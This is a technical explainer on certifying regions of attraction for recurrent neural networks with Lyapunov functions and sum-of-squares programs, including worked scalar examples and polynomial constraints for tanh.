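# Verifying region-of-attraction bounds for recurrent neural networks with sum-of-squares programs

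## The region of attraction of a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network (RNN) has an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates at each time step from the previous state and any new input. Engineers use RNNs to model physical systems whose equations they don't know. They record how a system responds over time, train a network to reproduce the recordings, and then use the network to make predictions or design controllers. With no input, the network is a dynamical system whose state may settle at one resting point or another, oscillate, or grow without limit, depending on where it starts. The region of attraction of a resting point is the set of starting states from which the network settles there.

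Simulation can suggest where this region lies, but each run covers one starting state and a finite number of steps. A proof must cover a continuum of starting states and all future times. Sum-of-squares programming, a branch of convex optimisation, can find such proofs automatically when polynomials describe the network. The proofs use the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's idea of finding an energy-like quantity that falls at every step.

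### Two forms of the network

Many RNNs fit one compact equation. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, work with a class that, with zero input, takes the form

x⁺ = Ax + Bσ(Cx).

The vector x holds the internal states, x⁺ is its value one step later, and training fixes the matrices A, B and C. The activation function σ acts on each entry of Cx separately. La Bella and colleagues assume that σ is increasing, passes through the origin with slope 1, is never steeper than that, and stays between −1 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the algebraic sigmoid (AlgSig), x/√(1+x²), both meet these conditions. In *Convex Optimization and Machine Learning for Scalable Verification and Control*, Shen (2020) replaces tanh with AlgSig because polynomial constraints describe AlgSig exactly.

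Networks for long sequences usually have gates, which multiply signals together. The best-known design is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), with three gates. van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, kept only the forget gate f, which sets how much of the old state survives each step. They called the result JANET, for "just another network", and it reached 99% accuracy on a standard test of handwritten digits, against 98.5% for the full LSTM. Its state c follows

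c⁺ = f ⊙ c + (1 − f) ⊙ τ_c,

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry and τ_c is a vector of tanh values. The gate f is a logistic function with values between 0 and 1, and the logistic function is a rescaled tanh: it equals ½(1 + tanh(z/2)) at z. Substituting this, and absorbing the inner factor of ½ into the weights, gives the form that Shen verifies:

c⁺ = ½(c + c⊙τ_f + τ_c − τ_f⊙τ_c), with τ_f = tanh(W_f c) and τ_c = tanh(W_c c).

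Shen leaves out the constant offsets (biases) inside the tanh, so the zero state maps to itself.

The gated form behaves differently from the additive one far from the origin. Each new entry of c is a weighted average of the old entry and a number between −1 and 1, so no entry can exceed the larger of its starting size and 1. The state of a JANET without input therefore stays bounded, and if it starts outside the region of attraction, it either settles at another resting point or keeps moving. The resting points are the solutions of c = tanh(W_c c), so the forget gate does not affect where they lie, though it does affect which starting states lead to which of them. In the additive form, a large enough A can drive the state to infinity, because the correction Bσ(Cx) saturates while Ax keeps growing.

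An RNN in a control problem can model the system or control it. When it models the system, it is analyzed by itself, and its region of attraction is a set of the network's own states. Shen trains such a network on recorded outputs, together with a map from a short stretch of measurements to a starting state, and asks which starting states lead to zero. The entries of a starting state may have no physical meaning, so it can be more useful to describe the region by the measurement histories that produce those states.

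When a network controls a system, the two form a feedback loop, and the region of attraction is a set in the joint space of the network's and the system's states. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in this role. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) connects an RNN model to an RNN controller, which makes a single larger RNN. All of these systems have the form x⁺ = f(x), so the same stability theory covers them. The practical value of a proof depends on the network's role, because a guarantee about a network model applies to the physical system only as far as the model is accurate.

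### Stability and the region itself

An equilibrium of x⁺ = f(x) is a state that f maps to itself. Shifting coordinates puts it at the origin, so f(0) = 0. The stability definitions here follow *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018). The origin is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x₀| < δ implies |x_t| < ε at all later times t. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory from some small ball around it converges to it. It is globally asymptotically stable if it is stable and trajectories from every starting state converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of all x₀ for which x_t tends to 0.

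A quick test usually determines whether the origin is asymptotically stable. It computes the eigenvalues of the matrix that gives the linear approximation of f at the origin. If all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the origin is asymptotically stable, and if any is larger than 1 in absolute value, it is unstable. For the additive form the matrix is A + BC, and for JANET it is ½(I + W_c), where I is the identity matrix. The test does not determine the size of the ball of convergence, which could be too small to be useful.

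Global stability would remove the problem, but it is often too strong a requirement. Bof and colleagues note that a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium is the only equilibrium of its system, so a second equilibrium rules out global stability. La Bella and colleagues call their own global condition "often too conservative to be of practical use" and turn to regional conditions that come with an estimate of the region of attraction. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) also moves from global to regional conditions, for a related stability property that covers inputs as well. Under mild assumptions, its conditions can always hold in a small enough region.

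One also cannot expect to compute the region exactly. Detailleur and colleagues point out that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general even with a single neuron in the loop, so no efficient algorithm is likely to cover every case. The realistic goal is an inner estimate, a set that provably lies inside the region of attraction. Every state in this set converges, though the set may leave out other states that also converge.

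A network with one state is small enough to solve by hand, and it will serve as a yardstick for the methods in later sections:

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8σ(x).

This is the additive form with A = 1.2, B = −0.8 and C = 1. Near the origin σ(x) is close to x, so x⁺ is about 0.4x and the state shrinks quickly. Far out σ saturates, and the state grows by nearly 20% per step. Somewhere in between lies a border. With σ(x) = x/√(1+x²), dividing by x gives

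x⁺/x = 1.2 − 0.8/√(1+x²).

This ratio increases from 0.4 towards 1.2 as |x| grows. It equals 1 when √(1+x²) = 4, so the points x = ±√15 ≈ ±3.87 are equilibria. When |x| < √15, the ratio lies between 0.4 and 1, so the state keeps its sign and shrinks. This lowers the ratio further, so the state converges to 0 at least geometrically. When |x| > √15, the ratio exceeds 1 and rises as the state grows, so the state diverges to infinity. The region of attraction is therefore exactly the open interval |x| < √15.

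With σ = tanh the argument is the same, but the border is where tanh(x) = x/4, at |x| ≈ 4.00. Although the two activations look almost identical on a graph, a trajectory starting at 3.9 diverges under AlgSig, where the next state is 3.905, and converges under tanh, where it is 3.881. A proof about the system with one activation therefore does not transfer to the system with the other.

### Why following the network step by step fails

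The direct way to find where a set of starting states goes is to apply f to the set repeatedly. For an RNN, this is called unrolling. It means copying the network once per time step and joining the copies into a long feedforward network, which has no loops and for which verification tools exist.

Verifying an unrolled network takes longer as the horizon grows. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, count (t − 1)·n extra neurons for t steps of a network with n memory units, and the worst-case time for exact verification is exponential in the number of neurons. On a small speaker-recognition network, an unrolling tool had not finished a 180-step query after 24 hours. The method that Jacoby and colleagues propose replaces the unrolled copies of the network with bounds on each memory unit that widen linearly with time, and it took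 2.5 seconds. On a larger set of 2,850 queries, it proved 1,919 and left the rest undecided. It generally proved fewer at longer horizons because the bounds kept loosening while the neurons' actual values mostly did not grow.

Faster verifiers avoid the exponential computation by enclosing each activation between simple but loose bounds. Lin and Hong (2026) explain in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* that the error from each enclosure feeds back through the recurrent connections and adds to the next step's error, until the verifier fails to certify true properties. Splitting a neuron's range in two tightens the bounds, but splitting every doubtful neuron makes the number of cases grow exponentially.

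The scalar example shows how bad this can get with plain interval arithmetic, which gives the crudest bounds. Suppose the starting state lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic finds the ranges of 1.2x and −0.8σ(x) separately and adds them, ignoring that both terms depend on the same x. After one step it gives a range of ±0.20, where the true range is ±0.04. After seven steps the true range has shrunk toward zero, to ±0.00017, but interval arithmetic gives ±5.03, which extends past the border at 3.87 and so cannot rule out divergence.

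Better bounds keep track of the shared x and lose much less precision per step, though they still lose some. *CROWN*, a widely used verifier, encloses activations between straight lines and carries the resulting linear bounds through the whole network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports tests on gated networks in which the input change CROWN could certify was a tenth as large at a distance of 64 steps as for adjacent steps. The time per bound grew roughly as the square of the distance. These tests, like those of Jacoby and colleagues and of Lin and Hong, concern how altered inputs affect a network's output rather than where its state settles, but the bounds pass through the same kind of recurrence.

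Zhang and Xu show that looseness can be avoided for networks with the piecewise-linear ReLU activation, max(0, x), by computing the exact set of reachable states at each step without building the unrolled network. Their sets need binary variables to record whether each neuron's input is above or below zero. To limit the number of these variables, they also offer a version that goes back to approximating some neurons.

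Even exact sets would not prove convergence on their own, because convergence concerns infinitely many steps and any such calculation stops after finitely many. The calculation could complete a proof only by showing that all trajectories have entered a set already known, from some other argument, to lie in the region of attraction.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Lyapunov's approach drops the trajectory altogether. Pick a function V of the state that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and check that one application of f lowers it:

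V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and V(f(x)) < V(x) for x ≠ 0.

These conditions do not involve time. As Shen remarks, the dynamics enter only through V(f(x)), so verifying them does not require knowing the state at any particular time. Checking a single step from an arbitrary state also covers every later step.

If the three conditions hold everywhere and V grows without bound far from the origin, the origin is globally asymptotically stable. The regional version uses a sublevel set, Ω = {x : V(x) ≤ ρ} for some ρ > 0. If f and V are continuous, Ω is bounded, and the three conditions hold at every point of Ω, then Ω lies inside the region of attraction. The proof is a shortened form of the one that Bof and colleagues give.

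If the network starts at any x₀ in Ω, then V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) ≤ ρ because V does not increase, so x₁ is also in Ω. By repetition, so is every later state. Ω is thus an invariant set, meaning that no trajectory leaves it. Since V(x_t) never increases and never falls below 0, it approaches some limit v ≥ 0. If v were positive, the whole trajectory would stay in the set where v ≤ V(x) ≤ ρ. This set is closed and bounded and excludes the origin, so the drop V(x) − V(f(x)) has a smallest value γ > 0 on it. V would fall by at least γ at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. Hence V(x_t) tends to 0. Within Ω, V is close to zero only near the origin, so x_t tends to 0 as well.

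Boundedness matters here. On an unbounded set the drops could become ever smaller as the state moved outwards, and no positive γ need exist.

Some verifiers can check the conditions only inside a box, so the theorem needs an extra condition. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires f(x) to lie in the box for every state x in the box with V(x) < ρ. Without this requirement, a discrete-time system could jump to a state outside the box, where the verifier has not checked V. The paper also requires V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction at each step, V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) with κ > 0. This gives a rate of convergence, since after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value.

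For the scalar example, take V(x) = x². Its change over one step is

V(x⁺) − V(x) = x²·[(1.2 − 0.8/√(1+x²))² − 1].

The expression in round brackets is the ratio x⁺/x from before, which is always positive and is below 1 exactly when |x| < √15. So V decreases at every nonzero state inside the border and nowhere else. Every level ρ below 15 gives a valid inner estimate, the interval |x| ≤ √ρ, and together these intervals fill the region of attraction. The level ρ = 15 fails because the endpoints x = ±√15 are equilibria, where V stays constant. With tanh, the same V works for every ρ below about 15.98.

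The method looks better in one dimension than it does in general, because the region and the sublevel sets of x² are both intervals around the origin. With more states, the sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids while the region can have almost any shape, so how much of it the estimate recovers depends on V. The standard choice near the origin uses the matrix M of the linear approximation. If M passes the eigenvalue test, one solves MᵀPM − P = −Q for P, with any positive definite Q, and V(x) = xᵀPx then decreases in some neighbourhood of the origin.

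Farther from the equilibrium, a suitable V may be known to exist but still be hard to compute. Bof and colleagues prove that one exists around any equilibrium to which nearby trajectories converge exponentially fast, but they construct it by summing |x_t|² along those trajectories, which again requires the step-by-step calculation. A practical method has to search for V among functions with a fixed formula. It must then prove that V(f(x)) < V(x) at every nonzero point of a set that may have ten or more dimensions, where f contains a tanh or a square root. Checking sample points, however many, does not by itself prove the inequality.

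## Sum-of-squares programs as proofs of positivity

If f and V are both polynomials, so is the drop V(x) − V(f(x)), and proving stability reduces to showing that this drop is positive away from the origin. Exact algorithms can settle any such question, but Kamyar and Peet (2014), in *Polynomial Optimization with Applications to Stability Analysis and Control*, report that the running time of the general method, quantifier elimination, is doubly exponential in the number of variables. An efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist, because deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative is NP-hard from degree four upwards. Sum-of-squares programming looks for only one kind of proof, which a computer can search for efficiently.

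### The Gram matrix

A polynomial p is a sum of squares (SOS) if p = q₁² + … + q_r² for some polynomials q₁, …, q_r. Such a p is never negative. To test whether p, of degree 2d, has this form, list all monomials up to degree d in a vector v(x) and look for a symmetric matrix Q with

p(x) = v(x)ᵀQv(x), Q positive semidefinite,

meaning that Q has no negative eigenvalue. Q is the Gram matrix of p. If it exists, one can factor it as Q = LᵀL, and p is then the sum of the squared entries of Lv(x). Conversely, any sum of squares gives a suitable Q, with the coefficients of the q's as the rows of L. Matching the coefficients of p on both sides gives linear equations in the entries of Q. Finding a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies linear equations is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard solvers handle in polynomial time to any fixed accuracy.

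Take p(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 2 with v = (1, x, x²). The equations leave one entry of Q free, because x² arises both as x·x and as 1·x². If a stands for the free number, the rows of Q are

(2, 0, −1−a), (0, 2a, 0), (−1−a, 0, 1).

Q is positive semidefinite exactly when a ≥ 0 and (1+a)² ≤ 2, so any a from 0 to √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 gives a sum-of-squares decomposition of p. With a = 0 the decomposition is (x² − 1)² + 1, and with a = 1/4 it is (x² − 5/4)² + x²/2 + 7/16. The obvious choice, a = −1, puts the coefficients of p on the diagonal, but it does not prove that p is positive because one of those coefficients, −2, is a negative eigenvalue of Q.

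Some non-negative polynomials have no such decomposition. David Hilbert showed in 1888 that the two properties coincide only for polynomials in one variable, for quadratics, and for polynomials of degree four in two variables. Theodore Motzkin gave the first explicit counterexample nearly 80 years later:

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is non-negative because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². However, M is not a sum of squares of polynomials. Suppose it were, with each squared polynomial q of degree at most three. M equals 1 on both coordinate axes, so every q is constant on each axis and can contain only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy². The coefficient of x²y² in the sum is then the sum of the squares of the xy coefficients, which cannot be −3.

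A higher degree closes the gap in this case, since

(x² + y²)²M = x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)² + (x² − y²)²,

and the right-hand side is a sum of squares. Kamyar and Peet cite a 1927 theorem of Emil Artin by which every non-negative polynomial is a ratio of two SOS polynomials. Artin's proof does not show how to construct them.

Higher degrees are expensive. For n variables and degree 2d, v has C(n+d, d) entries, and Q has that many rows:

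| Variables n | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 70 |
| 12 | 13 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |
| 32 | 33 | 561 | 6,545 | 58,905 |

Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, reports the computation needed for a 12-state quadrotor model. The program had one large Gram matrix for each of 24 moments along a flight path. At degree four, one round took about 4.6 minutes, most of it spent building the SDP rather than solving it. At degree six, the number of unknowns grew 24-fold, and the run did not finish on a computer with 32 GB of memory.

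Polynomial degrees grow faster for discrete-time systems than for the continuous-time systems in most of this literature. Substituting f into V multiplies their degrees, so a quadratic V and a cubic f give a polynomial of degree six. In continuous time, the corresponding expression, the gradient of V times f, has degree four.

### Positivity on a set

A regional proof needs the drop to be positive only inside the sublevel set, and outside it the drop may well be negative. Multipliers bring this restriction into the program. Suppose the set consists of the points where g(x) ≥ 0. If there is an SOS polynomial μ such that

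p − μg is SOS,

then p ≥ μg everywhere. Where g ≥ 0, the product μg is also non-negative, so p is too. This argument is the S-procedure. Several inequalities get one multiplier each. A constraint h(x) = 0 gets a multiplier of any sign, because the product vanishes wherever the constraint holds.

A polynomial version of the scalar network x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8σ(x) shows the method at work. Near zero the algebraic sigmoid is close to x − x³/2, which turns the network into

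x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.4x³.

The border of this cubic system's region of attraction is at |x| = √1.5 ≈ 1.22, far inside the network's border at 3.87, so a proof about the cubic does not apply to the network. Jaffar also replaces the true dynamics with a cubic approximation, then tests the result on the true system. None of the 39,000 states sampled for each computed set violated the condition, which Jaffar counts as evidence but not a guarantee.

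With V(x) = x², the drop for the cubic system is

p(x) = x² − 0.16x²(1 + x²)² = 0.16x²(1.5 − x²)(3.5 + x²).

The sublevel set is g(x) = ρ − x² ≥ 0. Choose μ(x) = 0.16x²(3.5 + x²), which is a sum of squares. Then

p − μg = 0.16(1.5 − ρ)x²(3.5 + x²).

For every ρ below 1.5, the right-hand side is a sum of squares and is zero only at the origin. On the sublevel set, p is at least as large as the right-hand side, so V decreases at every nonzero state there. The union of the proven intervals is the cubic system's region of attraction.

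Multipliers can also handle an activation function without approximating it by a polynomial. Shen gives a small example with x⁺ = (x + tanh x)/3. Write z for tanh x, and keep only the fact that z lies between 0 and x, which the inequality z(x − z) ≥ 0 expresses. With V = 4x² and the constant multiplier 1, the condition concerns

4x² − 4(x + z)²/9 − z(x − z) = (32x² − 17xz + 5z²)/9,

which is positive for all (x, z) other than (0, 0) because 17² is less than 4·32·5. This proves global stability for tanh and for every other function in the same range. The pairs (x, z) that satisfy the inequality do not form a convex set, but the program is still convex because its unknowns are the coefficients of V and the multiplier, not x and z.

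Finding a multiplier proves positivity, but a polynomial can be positive on a set even if no multiplier of the chosen degree exists. Theorems called Positivstellensätze give conditions under which some set of multipliers must exist. Kamyar and Peet compare the main versions for a polynomial p that is strictly positive where K inequalities hold. Putinar's version needs K + 1 SOS polynomials, provided that a similar SOS condition certifies that the set is bounded. Schmüdgen's requires only that the set be bounded, but it also uses products of the constraints and needs up to 2^K SOS polynomials. With 20 constraints, Putinar's version needs 21 SOS polynomials and Schmüdgen's up to 1,048,576. Stengle's version covers unbounded sets but multiplies p by an unknown polynomial, which makes the problem nonconvex if p also contains unknowns. These guarantees do not apply directly to a Lyapunov drop,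 because it is zero at the origin and so not strictly positive there.

### Where convexity ends

Written for an unknown Lyapunov function, the conditions are that the polynomials

- V − ε|x|²,
- μ, and
- V − V(f(x)) − μ·(ρ − V) − ε|x|²

are all SOS, where a small ε > 0 makes the inequalities strict away from the origin. The term V(f(x)) causes no trouble, since f is known and the coefficients of V enter linearly. The products μρ and μV do cause trouble, because an SDP allows unknowns to appear only linearly. Olucak and Cunis (2026), in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm*, point out that the corresponding continuous-time problem cannot go directly to an SDP solver for the same reason. The problem is bilinear, meaning that it becomes linear in some of the unknowns once the others are fixed.

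If V is given in advance, only the product μρ remains. Since ρ is a single number, one can fix it, solve for μ, and adjust ρ by bisection. This line search works because a multiplier valid for one level is valid for every lower level. Lowering ρ by s adds sμ, which is SOS, to the last condition. Shen describes this as the more popular of two established ways to verify a given V, and *A numerical Koopman-based framework to estimate regions of attraction* (2026) also uses bisection to find the levels between which a given V decreases.

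When V is unknown too, the usual method is alternation:

1. Find a starting V from the linear approximation at the origin, and a small ρ for which it works.
2. Hold V and ρ fixed and solve for μ.
3. Hold μ fixed and solve for a new V and ρ that enlarge the estimate.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the improvement becomes negligible.

*Impact of Reduced-Order Modelling on Sum-of-Squares Region-of-Attraction Certification* (2026) applies a version of this to power converters, stopping when a round improves the estimate by less than 0.5%, or after 40 rounds. Multiplying V and ρ by the same number leaves the set unchanged, so a program that maximises ρ must also fix the scale of V. Jaffar does this by setting the value of V at one point.

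After a successful start, later steps of the alternation can fail only because of numerical problems, since the previous solution still satisfies the constraints. The objective therefore never gets worse, but it may stop improving before it reaches the best value. The starting guess can fail, however. Jaffar, whose program looks for small sets around a planned trajectory, tried 16 starting guesses on a three-state vehicle. Seven violated the required bounds at the ends of the trajectory, and another four had no valid multipliers in the first step. The remaining five led to sets whose volumes differed by only 4.6%.

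Alternation can still give very good estimates. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) shows this on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state test problem, where the estimate grows until its boundary nearly matches the true one. Olucak and Cunis instead update all the unknowns together by solving a sequence of convex problems that approximate the bilinear one near the current guess. They prove that the method converges from starting points close enough to a solution, and in their benchmarks it needed far fewer iterations than alternation.

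### From a numerical answer to a proof

SDP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so the Q they return satisfies the coefficient equations only approximately and may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Roux, 2022) gives an example where the result is badly wrong. For a program loop that replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by −x₁, the solver returned, without warning, a polynomial that was supposed to stay non-negative as the loop runs. Its value is about 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1.45 and about −25 one step later.

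If every eigenvalue of Q is well above zero, one can correct small errors by adjusting Q until the equations hold exactly, without making any eigenvalue negative. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) describes a procedure that rounds the entries of Q to fractions and then projects the result onto the matrices that satisfy the equations. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the computed Q and δ the distance from Q to those matrices. The final matrix is guaranteed to be positive semidefinite if rounding moves Q by less than √(m² − δ²).

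The polynomial x⁴ − 2x² + 2 has this margin, since any a strictly between 0 and 0.41 gives a positive definite Q. If the constant is 1 instead of 2, the polynomial is (x² − 1)² and only a = 0 works. Q then has zero eigenvalues, and even a tiny error in a can make one of them negative. Optimisation tends to produce this situation, as in the cubic example, where the remainder 0.16(1.5 − ρ)x²(3.5 + x²) shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1.5. It is therefore sensible to stop slightly below the largest ρ before rounding.

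Lyapunov programs also lack a margin because the drop is zero at the origin. This forces the diagonal entry of Q for the constant monomial to be zero, so Q cannot be positive definite. Leaving the monomial 1 out of v fixes this. Other cases are harder to avoid. *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (Monniaux, 2009) shows that a related use of SDPs, to prove that polynomial inequalities have no common solution, generally leads to degenerate problems that are hard to solve numerically.

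Once Q has exact fractions as entries, one can check the proof without trusting the solver by expanding vᵀQv, comparing coefficients, and confirming that Q is positive semidefinite. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) checks semidefiniteness by computing the principal minors of the matrix, which takes only additions and multiplications. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023), in *ValidSDP*, do such checks inside the proof assistant Coq. One could also run the whole optimisation in exact arithmetic, but *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) notes that this works only for small problems.

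### When the search fails

A program can be infeasible even when the equilibrium is stable and the chosen V is valid. In the cubic example, suppose μ has degree at most two. The drop contains the term −0.16x⁶, which μ·(ρ − x²) cannot cancel because it reaches only degree four. The program is therefore infeasible for every ρ > 0, although V decreases throughout the region of attraction. Allowing μ to have degree four makes the program feasible for every ρ below 1.5.

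An SOS search can also fail because some non-negative polynomials are not SOS. In *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) construct a two-state system for which V = ½(x² + y²) proves global stability, but its rate of decrease is a shifted copy of Motzkin's polynomial, which is non-negative but not SOS. They prove that the only quadratics that work are multiples of V, so an SOS search over quadratics must fail. A search at degree four succeeded.

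For some stable systems no polynomial will do at any degree. Ahmadi and Parrilo give the example, found with Miroslav Krstic,

ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y,

where the dot denotes the rate of change in continuous time. Every trajectory converges to the origin, but x can first grow enormously. A trajectory that starts at (1, k), with k > 1, later passes through (e^(k−1)/k, 1). A Lyapunov function that proves global stability must grow without bound far from the origin and be smaller at the later point than at the earlier one. If V is a polynomial, its value at (1, k) grows at most like a power of k, while its value at the later point grows exponentially, so for large k the requirement fails.

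Even when a system has a polynomial Lyapunov function, the system's size doesn't limit the degree that function may need. Ahmadi and Parrilo construct stable cubic systems with two states for which the lowest possible degree of a polynomial Lyapunov function is arbitrarily high. They also prove that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard for cubic systems. The proof takes a polynomial W whose terms all have degree four and uses the system ẋ = −∇W(x), in which the state moves downhill on W. The origin is asymptotically stable exactly when W is positive everywhere else, and such a W can encode a hard logic problem. The same construction shows that deciding whether the unit ball lies inside the region of attraction is NP-hard. Vladimir Arnold asked in the 1970s whether any algorithm can decide stability for polynomial systems, and Ahmadi and Parrilo leave that question open.

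These theorems concern polynomial differential equations, so they do not automatically apply to a network that updates in discrete steps and contains tanh. They are also less discouraging for regional analysis than for global analysis, because the growth argument against polynomials relies on starting points arbitrarily far from the equilibrium, which a bounded estimate excludes. Ahmadi and Parrilo cite a result of Matthew Peet that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on bounded sets if trajectories near the equilibrium converge exponentially fast. The known bounds on its degree depend on quantities that one cannot compute in advance, such as the convergence rate, so in practice one raises the degree until the program succeeds or becomes too large to solve.

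## Turning activation functions into polynomial constraints

A sum-of-squares program accepts only polynomials, and tanh does not satisfy any polynomial equation. Replacing tanh with a Taylor polynomial changes the system and its region of attraction, as the cubic version of the scalar network showed. Instead, we can keep the network as it is and write polynomial equations and inequalities that link each activation's input to its output.

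### Lifting variables

We represent the output of each activation with a new variable, called a lifting variable. In the additive network, writing z for σ(Cx) turns the update into x⁺ = Ax + Bz, which is linear in x and z together. JANET's update is already quadratic in the state c and its lifting variables, the vectors τ_f and τ_c.

On its own, this step removes the activation's effect, because z can now take any value. Polynomial constraints have to relate z to the activation's input. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) consider a network's description exact if the constraints allow only the network's true output for each input. If the constraints allow other values too, the program has to prove that V falls for all of them. Such a proof still covers the real network, whose z is among the allowed values.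 But a proof may not exist, because some of the other values could belong to unstable systems.

The extra variables also make the program larger. A JANET with 10 units has 10 states and 20 activations, which gives the program 30 variables. With a quadratic V, the term V(c⁺) has degree four, and the Gram matrix can have 496 rows, compared with 66 for a quartic in the 10 states alone. Detailleur and colleagues also let V depend on the lifting variables. This makes V more flexible, but it adds the lifting variables' values at the next step and doubles the number of variables.

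### Four bounds on tanh

For b = tanh(a), Shen uses four quadratic inequalities:

- sector: b(b − a) ≤ 0
- saturation: (b − 1)(b + 1) ≤ 0
- upper shifted sector: (b − β)(b − a − α) ≤ 0
- lower shifted sector: (b + β)(b − a + α) ≤ 0

Here β is any number between 0 and 1, and α = β − tanh⁻¹(β).

The sector inequality keeps b between 0 and a, as in the earlier tanh example, and the saturation inequality keeps it between −1 and 1. The upper shifted sector uses the point on the curve at height β, where the input is a₀ = tanh⁻¹(β). The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so to the right of a₀, b is at least β and at most β + (a − a₀), which equals a + α. To the left, b is at least a + α and at most β. In both cases b lies between β and a + α, so (b − β)(b − a − α) ≤ 0. Changing the signs of a and b gives the lower shifted sector.

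Shen picks β = 0.77 by eye, which gives a₀ ≈ 1.02 and α ≈ −0.25, and reports that values from 0.65 to 0.8 work about as well. The range of b that remains depends on a:

| Input a | tanh(a) | Sector and saturation only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1.02 | 0.770 | 0 to 1 | 0.77 only |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0 to 1 | 0.77 to 1 |

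The shifted sectors pin the curve at ±1.02 and considerably tighten the bounds for larger inputs, but they don't tighten them for inputs smaller than 0.25.

The constraints carry over to the other common sigmoids once these are scaled to run from −1 to 1 with a slope of at most 1, and each activation's own inverse replaces tanh⁻¹. Shen states that the constraints hold for any odd function with bounded values, which is too broad because the derivation also needs a slope between 0 and 1. The sine function, for example, is odd and bounded, but at a = 3π/2 it equals −1 and violates the sector inequality.

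These inequalities describe a single moment. Shen adds one that links successive steps, a type that control engineers call an integral quadratic constraint. It starts from the product a·tanh(a), which is positive except at a = 0. In the simple system a⁺ = tanh(a), the product changes over one step by

tanh(a)·(tanh(a⁺) − a) ≤ tanh(a)·(tanh(a) − a) < 0 for a ≠ 0,

because tanh(a⁺) is no larger in size than a⁺, which is tanh(a). The same reasoning works inside a network, where a is the input to one activation and a⁺ is its input one step later. The product then changes by at most (a⁺)² − ab, which is a polynomial in the states and lifting variables. The Lyapunov function can therefore include a positive multiple of ab without any new variable for the next output.

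### A stable network that the bounds cannot certify

The tanh version of the scalar example is x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x). Its region of attraction is |x| < 4.00, which can be proved with V(x) = x². With a lifting variable b for tanh(x), the update becomes x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8b, and the four static constraints allow b = 0 whenever |x| ≤ 0.25. A proof based on these constraints must therefore also cover the unstable system x⁺ = 1.2x near the origin.

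No continuous Lyapunov function can do that. Suppose V(1.2x) < V(x) for all nonzero x up to 0.25. Start at 0.25 and keep dividing by 1.2 to get 0.208, 0.174, 0.145 and so on. Under x⁺ = 1.2x, each of these points moves to the one before it, so V must be larger at each point than at the one before. But the points approach 0, where V is 0, so by continuity the values of V must also approach 0, which is impossible if they keep rising from the positive number V(0.25). This argument holds for V of any degree and on any interval around the origin, so raising the degree or shrinking the estimate doesn't help.

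The dynamic constraint does not help either. At b = 0 the bound (a⁺)² − ab equals 1.44x², which is positive, so V would have to fall by even more. Adding more shifted sectors shrinks the interval around the origin where b = 0 is allowed, but no finite number of them removes it. With β = 0.65, for example, the interval ends at 0.13 instead of 0.25.

The same thing happens in any additive network x⁺ = Ax + Bσ(Cx). Close to the origin the constraints allow z = 0, so A has to be stable by itself. If the trained A has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value and only the activations pull the state back, these bounds cannot prove stability. The sector inequality alone was enough to verify the earlier example x⁺ = (x + tanh x)/3 because its A is 1/3.

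The bounds are less of an obstacle for JANET, because setting its lifting variables to zero leaves c⁺ = c/2, which is stable. With a single unit of weight w, the true slope at the origin is ½(1 + w), and the bounds admit slopes between that and ½. If the true slope is less than 1 in absolute value, so are all the admitted slopes, and the bounds don't rule out a proof near the origin. With several units, some combination of admitted slopes may be unstable even when the network is stable.

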